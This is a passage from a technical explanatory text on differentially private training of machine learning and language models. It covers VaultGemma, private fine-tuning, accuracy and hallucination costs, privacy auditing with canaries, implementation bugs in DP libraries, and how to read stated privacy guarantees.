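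Beyond a certain point, extra computing barely helps. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model had 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally might require 10²³ operations, data from a billion people and an ε of about 10. These figures are for training from scratch, and they suggest that a hospital with 50,000 patients should not try to build its own language model that way.

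### VaultGemma

Google used these laws, with some refinements, to plan VaultGemma, which it released in September 2025. The model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction, which is good evidence that the laws hold for a larger model of a different design.

VaultGemma trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, an earlier Google model. The developers shortened the text sequences to 1,024 tokens to free computing for larger batches. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. In each step, every chip computed gradients for 64 groups of four sequences before the model's parameters changed. In total, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly 53,000 per parameter.

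The result has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence, which is a strong guarantee for a sequence but a weaker one for a person whose data appears in many of them. *VaultGemma* compares its accuracy with that of two models trained without privacy, a recent one of the same size and a somewhat larger one from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
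| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |

According to Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* is as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. It trails newer non-private models most on TriviaQA, which tests recall of individual facts.

VaultGemma's developers tested it for memorisation by running the 50-token test on about a million training passages. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested for comparison had memorised some text. VaultGemma's low accuracy probably does not explain this, because GPT-2 scores about as well and reproduces training text. The test could miss passages that the model would reproduce only after many tries, but the privacy guarantee limits those too.

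No language model larger than VaultGemma seems to have been fully pretrained with differential privacy since. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a June talk by one of VaultGemma's developers, still used it as the example of differential privacy at production scale.

### Starting from a public model

A hospital can avoid most of this loss of accuracy and extra computing by taking a language model that someone else has trained on public text and using DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on the hospital's letters. The model has already learned the language, so it needs fewer noisy steps. Fine-tuning with LoRA also helps, because it trains far fewer parameters. Training 10 million parameters instead of a billion makes the noise vector in each update a tenth as long for the same σ, C and batch size.

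Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues tried this at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026). They took Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on public code, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on the company's internal code to suggest Kotlin completions. They built the private model only for research and did not deploy it.

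| | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning, ε ≈ 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the correct code (out of 100) | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Quality as judged by a language model (0 to 1) | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 |
| Longest run of matching lines (0 to 1) | 0.532 | 0.643 | 0.613 |
| AUC of a membership attack | not reported | 0.901 | 0.606 |

Private fine-tuning kept most of the improvement with only 80,000 code samples, compared with 8 million for ordinary fine-tuning. On the last two quality measures, the differences are several times the reported margins of error, although Grigorenko and colleagues call the differences in quality statistically insignificant.

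The privacy result is less convincing than the drop in AUC suggests. The two models were trained on different amounts of data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of DP-SGD. A few records could also be badly exposed even with an AUC of 0.606. At ε = 30, the guarantee allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 10 trillion, so the case for protection in practice depends on the attack having failed.

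Private fine-tuning can have much greater drawbacks when the dataset is small, as it did on the clinical cases used to test TRAP. A hospital with a few thousand letters should therefore not expect JetBrains' results.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also objected to the whole approach in 2022, arguing that calling such models private is misleading because text on the public web can itself be sensitive. People may have posted it for another purpose, or somebody else may have posted it about them. Private fine-tuning does not remove what the original model has memorised, and GPT-2, for example, could repeat private individuals' contact details. *VaultGemma* adds that the risk is greater for models with published parameters, because attackers can examine them directly.

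If the supposedly private data in an experiment also appears in the public training data, the fine-tuned model looks more accurate than it would be on unseen data, and the privacy guarantee does not cover what the model learned before fine-tuning. JetBrains reduced this problem by using internal code.

One reply is that the guarantee is still worth having for the people it covers. If Mary's letters were never on the web, private fine-tuning limits what the model can reveal about them, whatever it memorised earlier. Sinha has this narrower aim of protecting a particular fine-tuning dataset from extraction.

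Another reply is to make the pretraining private too, as Google did. This limits how much the model can reveal about any single passage of web text, but it lowers accuracy considerably. It also doesn't resolve the issue of consent, which McKenna and colleagues also raise, because people may object to a company using their text even if the model never repeats it. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model with differential privacy can reasonably say it has protected its patients' letters, but not that the whole model is private.

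### Patients from small groups

Average accuracy can change little even when accuracy for a small group falls sharply. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that DP-SGD lowers accuracy most for groups with few training records. If a model was already less accurate for a group, DP-SGD widened the gap.

Suppose a batch of 500 scans includes five from patients with a rare condition. After clipping, these five can add at most 5C to the sum in any direction, while the other 495 can add up to 495C. At σ = 4, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 4C, so it can easily hide what the five have in common. Clipping can also shorten their gradients more, because a model usually has longer gradients on records it gets wrong. Feldman argued that a model may need to memorise records like these.

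Later results are mixed. Farrand and colleagues found in 2020 that private training could reduce accuracy unequally across groups even when the groups were only slightly imbalanced and the privacy guarantee was weak. But Berrada and colleagues reported in 2023 that medical image classifiers pretrained on public data and then fine-tuned privately had no larger accuracy gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones. Public pretraining may particularly help small groups, because the model has already learned features that it could not learn from their few records with noise added. The hospital would still have to measure accuracy separately for each group, including patients with rare conditions.

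### More false statements

Differential privacy can also make a language model state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI products and related topics, most of which did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. The researchers asked each fine-tuned model to write these articles from their titles. Another language model split the results into separate claims and checked them against the real articles.

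| Training | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, the drop was statistically significant at ε = 8 but not at ε = 16. At ε = 8, the model did no better than one that had never seen the articles, so it had apparently learned almost nothing factual from them. It made up details in place of the facts it had failed to learn, rather than just omitting those facts. Facts that GPT-J already knew from its original training were largely unaffected.

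Human graders often disagreed with the automatic checker about whether an article supported a claim, but they found a larger effect. Among the AI articles with higher automatic scores, the graders found support for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of those made at ε = 16, though they graded only 15 articles in this group.

The effect was larger when the pretraining was private as well. On the science articles, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2, which is older than all of these articles, scored 39.1%.

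Ramesh and colleagues attribute the problem partly to noise spreading a model's probabilities over more tokens. This resembles sampling more randomly, but it can also change which token ranks first, so a wrong name may become more likely than the right one.

They also measured how often a fact must recur before a model learns it. They invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass to be learned, and at ε = 13 the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. With only five facts at each frequency, the exact thresholds are uncertain.

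The guarantee would allow the model to learn more than this. For a fact that appears in 60 records, group privacy at ε = 13 gives a combined ε of 780, which would allow the model to learn the fact perfectly. The noise that hides each record can therefore also keep the model from learning things that aren't about any one person, such as how doctors use a new drug.

Language models are usually judged by how well they predict text, which can fail to reveal that private training has made them less factually accurate. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately fine-tuned models often predicted an article's text better than the non-private model did, yet made more false claims about its subject. A hospital that wants such a model to draft discharge letters would have to check the facts in those drafts directly.

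### The least noise that can work

A developer might reduce σ to limit these effects, but Ertan and van Dijk proved that, for one pass over the data in M steps, a σ below 1/√(2 ln M) is incompatible with a strong privacy guarantee.

Their attacker knows every other record and sees every noisy update. At each step, the attacker subtracts the other records' gradients, which leaves only noise, except at the one step that used Mary's scan. The attacker then measures what remains along the direction of her gradient, in units of the noise's standard deviation. Her scan adds at most 1/σ to this measurement at that step. The largest of M draws of pure noise is at most about √(2 ln M) on average, or 4.3 for 10,000 steps. If 1/σ is larger than this, her step usually stands out, and the attacker can tell that her scan was in the training data.

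Adding steps hides her only slightly better, because the largest noise draw grows very slowly with the number of steps. With batches of 256, the threshold falls only from about 0.24 for a dataset of 1.3 million images to about 0.17 for one of 5.8 billion.

Ertan and van Dijk also trained image classifiers with σ set exactly at the threshold. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 25 passes over shuffled data:

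| Batch size | σ | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

Larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap, but with only 50,000 images, the largest batches allowed so few training steps that even the ordinary model trained poorly. The results probably overstate how much accuracy a careful developer would lose, because the researchers chose most of the training settings without noise and didn't adjust them after adding it.

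Reaching the threshold is also far from enough for a useful privacy guarantee. With batches of 128, ε was at least 19.5 after one pass through the training data and at least 219 after 25 passes.

The limit sets a minimum for σ, but accuracy depends more on σ/B, so a developer with enough data can meet it and still train a useful model by using large batches. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is about three times the threshold for 100,000 steps, and its huge batches kept the noise in each averaged gradient small. JetBrains used a σ of about 0.27 and made one pass over its data in roughly 156 steps. The threshold for that many steps is about 0.31, so its guarantee could not have been strong, although the membership attack mostly failed.

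That attack used only the finished model's outputs, while the theorem assumes an attacker who has observed all of training. Ertan and van Dijk therefore attribute the limit they found to this assumption, not to DP-SGD itself. The assumption is realistic for some federated learning, where a server may see every update, but a hospital that trains on its own machines and releases only the final parameters faces a weaker attacker.

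## Auditing a model that is said to be private

A privacy proof applies to an algorithm, but the code that trains the model may not implement that algorithm correctly. It may clip gradients wrongly, add too little noise, or choose batches in a way that the calculation of ε doesn't account for. Such errors are easy to miss because the model often trains better with them. An auditor therefore attacks the trained model and checks whether the attack succeeds more often than the claimed ε permits.

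### From an attack to a lower limit on ε

The auditor chooses a canary, such as a scan with a wrong label, and trains many models with it and many without it. They then run a membership attack on every model. The share of the first group in which the attack answers "member" is the TPR, and the share of the second group is the FPR. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to

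ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the attack has a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%. Ignoring δ and sampling error, ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0, so a developer who claimed ε = 1 would be wrong.

Sampling error matters, though. If an attack flagged one model trained with the canary and none trained without it, the formula would give an infinite ε on the strength of a single lucky guess. Auditors therefore use the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR, usually from Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for proportions. The table does this for the same 20% and 1%, at 95% confidence:

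| Models trained with the canary, and without it | Lowest plausible TPR | Highest plausible FPR | Lower limit on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 12.7% | 5.4% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 of each | 17.6% | 1.8% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 of each | 19.2% | 1.2% | 2.8 |

The number of models also limits how large an ε an audit can demonstrate. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, calculate that even an attack that guessed correctly in every one of 1,000 trials could show only that ε is at least 5.60. An audit of that size therefore could not disprove a claim of ε = 8.

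### Faults in real code

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, a published training method. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art. The auditors trained 100,000 models with one mislabelled digit added to the training set and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a model had been trained on the digit if its loss on that digit was below a threshold they had chosen using other models.

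The true positive rate was 4.922% and the false positive rate was 0.174%, which would give ε ≥ 3.3 if sampling error were ignored. With confidence intervals wide enough to keep the chance of a mistake below one in 10 billion, the lower bound on ε was still 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. Training a thousand models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

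The error came from averaging the loss over the batch, which divided each record's gradient by the batch size, 4,096, before the code clipped it. The code then set the noise as if one record could change the total by only 1/4,096 of the clipping limit, but one record could change it by the full limit, so the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096. The developers accepted the finding, but adding the right amount of noise made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other code.

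An audit of this kind shows that something is wrong but not where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that examines the program's internal steps. It runs the code on a dataset, records the output of every function that adds noise, and runs the code again with one record added or removed. In the second run, it forces those functions to return their earlier outputs. Everything computed outside them should then be identical, and any difference means private data has bypassed the noise. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise function changed by more than the maximum declared in the code.

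They tested 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations, including these:

- SmartNoise limited extreme values in the data, then computed its statistics from the original values.
- Diffprivlib's linear regression set the noise from the lower end of an attribute's range. For ages from 0 to 100, it would use 0² where it should use 100², and so add no noise to that term.
- MOSTLY AI's software ran two noisy calculations on the same column but counted the privacy loss of only one.
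- Opacus calculated the expected batch size from the exact number of training records, which is itself private if the guarantee covers adding or removing a record. This matters mainly for small datasets.

The auditors found no violations in the parts of JAX-Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy and OpenDP that they tested. They stopped at the first fault in each implementation, so the number of faults they found is a poor guide to how many remain.

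### Stronger canaries and stronger attackers

The Backpropagation Clipping error was large enough for a simple attack to expose. Finding smaller errors takes an attack that comes close to the proved limit, and early attacks did not. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) trained small networks on shopping records with a proved upper limit of 4 on ε. A standard membership attack showed only that ε was at least 0.04.

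Jagielski and colleagues raised it to 0.46 with better canaries (planted records). Earlier canaries relied on large gradients, which clipping shrinks. The new ones push the model in the direction in which the other records vary least, so that even a small gradient stands out. They sometimes planted several copies of a canary and divided the resulting ε by the number of copies.

In 2021, Nasr and colleagues tested increasingly powerful attackers. For a CIFAR-10 model with a proved ε of 4, an attacker who could only query the finished model and had to use an ordinary photograph as the canary reached a lower limit of 0.31 on ε. The most powerful attacker reached 3.6. This attacker saw every update and inserted a gradient of their choice. They also picked a dataset that the untrained model already labelled perfectly and set the learning rate to zero, so the other records contributed almost nothing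 and only the noise could hide the canary. The guarantee has to hold even under these settings, which nobody would use to train a real model.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) estimated a privacy loss close to the proved ε on ordinary datasets, using two training runs instead of thousands, in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*. Their attacker sees every update and measures how far each noisy sum of gradients points along the canary's gradient, so every step supplies a new observation. The auditor bounds the privacy loss of one step, then composes the steps to get a bound for the whole run.

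They also used the trade-off curve. If the auditor knows that the noise is Gaussian, the two error rates give

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR)

For a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%, this is 2.33 − 0.84 ≈ 1.48, which corresponds to ε ≈ 7.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The same attack gives only ε ≈ 3.0 when the auditor assumes nothing about the noise. In one comparison, the curve gave an accurate estimate from 1,000 observations, while the older calculation needed 100 million.

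In most of these experiments, the canary was in every batch. That tests clipping and noise, but it would not reveal if the code shuffled its data while the privacy calculation assumed Poisson sampling.

### Auditing in one training run

A developer who can afford to train a large model only once needs another approach. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, plant many canaries in the same model:

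1. Toss a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score every canary, for example by the model's loss on it.
4. Guess "included" for the canaries that look most like members and "left out" for those that look least like members. Make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Under pure differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1). Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given threshold than the number of heads in the same number of independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability. Because each canary is included independently, the auditor does not have to analyse the canaries as a group, which would give a much weaker result.

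If 90 of 100 guesses are right, this suggests ε = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Allowing for lucky guesses, the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 1.6. On CIFAR-10, with an attacker who saw every update, the method gave a lower bound of 1.8, compared with a proved upper bound of 4. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

Later work tries to narrow this gap. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) covers a variant in which the auditor includes one canary from each of several sets and guesses which one was included from each. *UniAud* (2025) reports that one-run audits can lose power as the number of canaries grows, partly because the canaries' results depend on one another. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) addresses canary design. It scores canaries by their loss because LiRA would need the reference models that a one-run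 audit is meant to avoid.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits an already released model using records known to be in or out of its training data. It compares ordinary audits to randomised trials and its own method to an observational study, because nobody chose at random which records went into training. The two groups may therefore differ for reasons other than membership, and the auditor has to correct for that.

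### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

Many audits also contain a statistical error. An attack needs a threshold, and auditors often try many and report the one that gives the highest ε. Some of that ε is due to chance, and a confidence interval that assumes one threshold fixed in advance does not account for this selection.

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, using simulated data for which they knew the true answer. Limits that should have been too high at most 5% of the time were too high up to 19.4% of the time, so an auditor using this method could wrongly accuse nearly one in five developers whose privacy claims are correct.

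One remedy is to choose the threshold on some of the scores and calculate the limit from the rest. Another, K-fold selection, repeats this with different splits and applies a stricter confidence level to each. Dorseuil and colleagues reran several well-known audits and recalculated their limits. The table gives averages for a proved ε of 4:

| Audit | Original method | Valid method |
|---|---|---|
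| Jagielski and colleagues (2020) | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| Steinke and colleagues (2023) | 2.04 | 1.65 |

Jagielski and colleagues had already used separate models to choose their threshold, so their limit was valid, and K-fold selection improved it. The other two figures fell, partly because the valid methods are overcautious, so the original figures may still be reasonable estimates of the leak. But they can't show that a developer has broken a guarantee, or that the proof is almost exact.

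### When the attacker sees only the final model

A hospital that publishes only its model's final parameters will usually find a large gap between the audited ε and the proved ε. Either the proof overstates what an attacker who sees only those parameters can learn, or the attacks used in the audit are too weak.

Better attacks have repeatedly narrowed the gap. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose the worst possible starting parameters, which the proof allows. With access only to the finished model, they reached an ε of 7.21 on 1,000 MNIST digits and 6.95 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, against a proved ε of 10. Dorseuil and colleagues found that valid thresholds lowered the result of one of their experiments from 9.14 to 8.06, which is still close to 10. A hospital does not always control the starting parameters,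 since it may fine-tune a model that someone else published.

Sampling error also exaggerates the gap. The query-only attack that gave 0.31 in 2021 had a TPR of 1.7% and an FPR of 0.2%. Those rates alone would suggest ε ≈ 2.1, but 1,000 trials were too few to establish it.

Evidence also suggests that the proof overstates how much ordinary training leaks. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's limits dropped to 6.48 and 4.96 on the full datasets. Random starting parameters also make a canary harder to detect. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, with a proved ε of 4, the limit was 0.75 when the auditor knew the starting values and 0.20 when they were random in the usual way. The standard proof does not account for this randomness. Hiding the intermediate steps provably strengthens the guarantee for convex models, though not in general.

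The proved ε seems close to the actual leakage for the attacker the proof assumes. It probably overstates the leakage to someone who sees only the final model and had no influence on training, though nobody knows by how much. A hospital in federated learning should assume the leakage could be as high as the proved ε, because the server may see every update.

### What a passed audit shows

Suppose the hospital has proved ε = 2 and its audit gives a lower limit of 0.3. The two figures are consistent, but the audit shows only that one attack, with one set of canaries, did not contradict the claim, not that ε is 0.3. In their description of JAX-Privacy, McKenna and colleagues consider the failure of a carefully designed attack strong evidence of privacy in practice. Such audits can also help a developer choose between training methods with the same proved ε.

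A weak audit can miss a serious error. The query-only attack found a lower bound of 0.31 on ε for a model whose proved ε was 4. If a developer had wrongly claimed ε = 0.5 for that model, the audit would not have caught the error. The hospital should therefore test its training code against an attacker who sees every update, even if it plans to release only the final parameters. It should also compare runs with and without a record, as Cebere and colleagues did, although their tool can find only faults that the chosen datasets trigger.

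Rare failures are the hardest to catch. Suppose a fault gave each patient's scan a 1 in 50,000 chance of being published. An auditor who trained 1,000 models with a canary would have only about a 2% chance of ever seeing the canary published.

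## Stating and reading a privacy claim

Suppose the hospital announces that its scan classifier is "differentially private with ε = 2". Mary cannot tell from this how well the model protects her. The number could refer to one of her scans or to all of them, and to one training run or to every run the hospital tried. A complete claim might read:

> The published parameters are differentially private with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, comparing datasets with and without one patient's whole set of scans. The guarantee covers the final training run and the nine runs we used to choose the learning rate, but not the public model we started from. It holds against someone who sees every noisy update. We sampled patients independently for each batch, as our privacy calculation assumes.

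### What can go wrong if a detail is missing

*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023), a guide written at Google, recommends reporting all these details, along with the accounting method and, where possible, the code.

A reader cannot compare two values of ε without knowing the δ for each. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, point out that a procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Even with both values, a reader may overestimate how well an attacker could do. For one image classifier, the pair allowed an attacker a true positive rate of 99.95% at a false positive rate of 10%, but the full trade-off curve allowed only 61%. They therefore propose reporting μ, the one number that defines a Gaussian trade-off curve. For that classifier,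 μ reproduced the exact curve to within 0.1 percentage points, while the pair was off by 21.7. With other kinds of noise, the trade-off curve may be less close to Gaussian, so a developer should check the fit before reporting μ.

The claim must also define neighbouring datasets, the two datasets that the guarantee compares. Depending on the definition, one dataset may differ from the other by adding or removing one unit, replacing it with another, or blanking it out so that it contributes nothing. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a pure guarantee of ε = 2 for adding or removing a patient gives a weaker guarantee of ε = 4 for replacing one. Two developers who both quote ε = 2 may therefore offer different protection.

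If a privacy claim doesn't say which stages it covers, readers may assume it covers all of them. *VaultGemma* describes private pretraining, but the model's tokenizer came from earlier Google models and was not built privately. Google also suggests in the model card that users could fine-tune VaultGemma on health or financial data. The pretraining guarantee would not cover those records, so the fine-tuning would have to be private too to protect them.

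A privacy claim should specify what the attacker can see. Some methods add noise only to a service's answers, and their guarantee fails if the developer later publishes the parameters. DP-SGD's guarantee covers every noisy update, so the hospital could publish intermediate checkpoints as well. The claim should also specify whether the developer holds the raw data. Under a "central" guarantee, people trust the developer with their raw data, while under a "local" one, each person's device adds noise before sending the data.

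If the developer shuffled the data but calculated ε for Poisson sampling, the real leak can be several times the stated ε. Ponomareva and colleagues advise such developers to also report an ε calculated without any privacy gain from random sampling.

Finally, tuning also uses the data. Suppose the hospital trains ten models with ε = 1 each and releases the most accurate. Mary's scans may have affected which model won, so the ε of the winning run alone understates the privacy loss. Simple composition gives a total ε of 10, and more careful methods can give less. Tuning on public scans would avoid this extra privacy loss.

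### What counts as one unit

Under pure differential privacy with ε = 2 per record, including one record can multiply an attacker's odds by at most about 7.4. If Mary has ten records, group privacy gives ε = 20 for all of them together, and the limit rises to about 485 million. The privacy claim is therefore strong for a patient with one record but guarantees Mary almost nothing.

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its developers packed documents into these sequences, each of which can hold several short documents or part of a long one. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units, so if a post about Mary fills one sequence and appears seven times, the combined ε is 14.

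The combined δ grows even faster. For k units, the general formula is

combined δ = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For ten VaultGemma sequences, this raises δ from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.8%. Calculations designed for DP-SGD give tighter limits, but a reader who knows only ε and δ cannot use them. The model card describes the protected unit only as an individual training example, which a reader could easily mistake for a whole document.

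Sequence length affects privacy as well as computation. If a developer cuts a 1,024-token letter into 32-token sequences, the privacy guarantee treats the letter as 32 separate units, and the same ε protects the whole letter far less.

To protect people equally, a developer can make each person's whole data the unit. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of doing this:

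- Keep at most k records from each person, then add enough noise to hide k records.
- Sample people instead of records at each step. Average the gradients of some of each person's records, clip that average, and add noise to the sum over people.

They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had 2 emails in the training data, but one had 5,049, so a guarantee for each email would have protected senders very unequally. The table shows the results for the first method with k = 10. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.

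| ε for each sender | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 19.5 |
| 8 | 28.5 |
| 3 | 31.5 |
| 1 | 35.2 |

Keeping more emails per sender gives the model more to learn from but requires more noise. At ε = 1, keeping five worked better than keeping ten. Privacy also worsened the results of the second method, which reached a perplexity of about 34.0 at ε = 1 and 29.9 at ε = 8. The effect was smaller on a collection of book summaries with each book as the privacy unit, where perplexity rose from 25.6 without privacy to 27.3 at ε = 1.

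Protecting patients instead of individual scans reduces the number of units to sample from. If the hospital has 500,000 scans from 50,000 patients, a batch of 500 scans contains 0.1% of the scans, but a batch of 500 patients contains 1% of the patients. Each patient is therefore sampled more often than each scan would be, which is part of the reason the hospital needs more noise for the same ε.

### Secrets in other people's text

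A guarantee for each user covers only the text in that user's own records. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) gives the example of Alice texting Bob about her divorce. If a developer deletes Alice's messages, Bob's reply still reveals the news. Even deleting their whole conversation may not remove it, because Bob may have repeated it to Charlie.

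Brown and colleagues argue that differential privacy suits information with clear borders, which language lacks because people use it to share things. For the same reason, a person cannot consent for everyone their messages mention. Like Tramèr and colleagues, they do not accept that text is safe to use just because it is on the public web. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for public use.

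Ponomareva and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that differential privacy addresses anonymisation, not consent or limits on data collection, and that it is hard to find a suitable unit of text to protect. They suggest protecting larger units, such as documents or users. They also argue that a useful model must reveal something about its data, so a formal guarantee of this kind may be the best available for data in general.

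If three people's messages mention Alice's divorce and each person has ε = 1, group privacy gives a combined ε of 3, which still limits the leak. Ramesh and colleagues' experiments also suggest that noisy training often fails to learn facts that appear only a few times. Neither point helps much when a hundred colleagues have discussed the divorce.

Brown and colleagues' rule would exclude discharge letters from the hospital's training data, because no patient meant them for the public. If the hospital trains on them anyway, it could treat a family's files as one unit when it knows the patients are related, though this would leave fewer units.

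### How large ε can be

The definition does not say which ε is acceptable. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest three tiers and advise developers to aim for the lowest they can:

| ε | Their description |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Strong formal guarantee |
| Up to 10 | Reasonable for many applications |
| Above 10 | Weak or no formal guarantee |

These tiers assume that the unit is a person, or that each person contributes only one record. VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to each sequence, so it does not automatically belong in the second tier. The limit of 10 is partly meant to preserve model accuracy. Ponomareva and colleagues acknowledge that ε = 10 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 22,000, and say that researchers have reached no consensus.

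Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, argue that such values provide little real privacy. Their co-author Josep Domingo-Ferrer has also questioned the threat from membership inference. They cite Dwork's advice to use values such as 0.01 or 0.1, or sometimes ln 3 (about 1.1). They note that at ε = 8, randomised response could let people give their true answer 99.97% of the time.

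They also tested ordinary methods for reducing overfitting. On CIFAR-10, dropout with L2 regularisation cut an attacker's advantage from 0.64 to 0.10 and raised the model's accuracy from 67% to 72%. Differential privacy reduced the advantage by a similar amount, but it left the model less accurate than moderate regularisation did, even with very large ε.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because it used standard attacks, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that label-only attacks could get past most regularisation. The comparison with randomised response also understates DP-SGD's protection. Randomised response leaks as much as its ε allows, so at ε = 8 the best attack is right 99.97% of the time. Gaussian noise with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ has a Gaussian differential privacy parameter μ of about 1.66, which limits the best possible attack to about 80% accuracy. This is much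 better protection than randomised response gives, though still weak.

Defenders of large ε values point out that the best membership attacks have failed against models with ε of 8 or more. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*. They consider an attacker who has a list of people and knows that the developer chose half of them at random, but not which half. The attacker's uncertainty about everyone else helps to hide any one person. In one simulation, a procedure with ε = 7.5 protected people against this attacker as well as ε = 0.1 would against one who knew who else was chosen, limiting the attacker's accuracy to 52.5%.

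However, the simulated procedure chose one option from a list rather than training a neural network. The benefit also shrank as the data became more varied, because some records then stood out. So a hospital should not count on this effect to protect its most unusual patients.

Other experiments found less protection. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack that reads a model's parameters and concluded that the benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

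The evidence a developer needs depends partly on the attack. Ponomareva and colleagues report that training a language model with ε = 320 for each example made extraction 15 times less successful. Extraction is harder than membership inference, so a large ε can prevent extraction without preventing membership inference. Ponomareva and colleagues advise developers who use an ε above 10 to add other evidence, such as audits, or to remove sensitive data before training. They still prefer a weak guarantee to none, because it lets a developer measure improvements and limits attacks that nobody has tried.

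*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025, NIST SP 800-226) arranges the factors that affect a guarantee in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common hazards in putting the mathematics into practice. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. No value of ε can justify that promise, because differential privacy limits only how much a release helps an attacker, who may already know enough to identify someone.

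### Reading three deployed claims

The table compares VaultGemma with two other deployments that Ponomareva and colleagues describe: the Spanish next-word model in Gboard (Google's phone keyboard) and Apple's collection of usage data from its devices. The last row gives ε multiplied by the number of units, ignoring δ.

| | VaultGemma | Gboard, Spanish | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy unit | 1,024-token sequence | Everything on one device | One user's data from one day |
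| ε | 2 | 8.9 | 2 to 16 |
| Neighbouring datasets | Blank out one unit | Blank out one unit | Add or remove one unit |
| ε for a person with several units | 20 for ten sequences | 17.8 for two devices | 20 to 160 for ten days |

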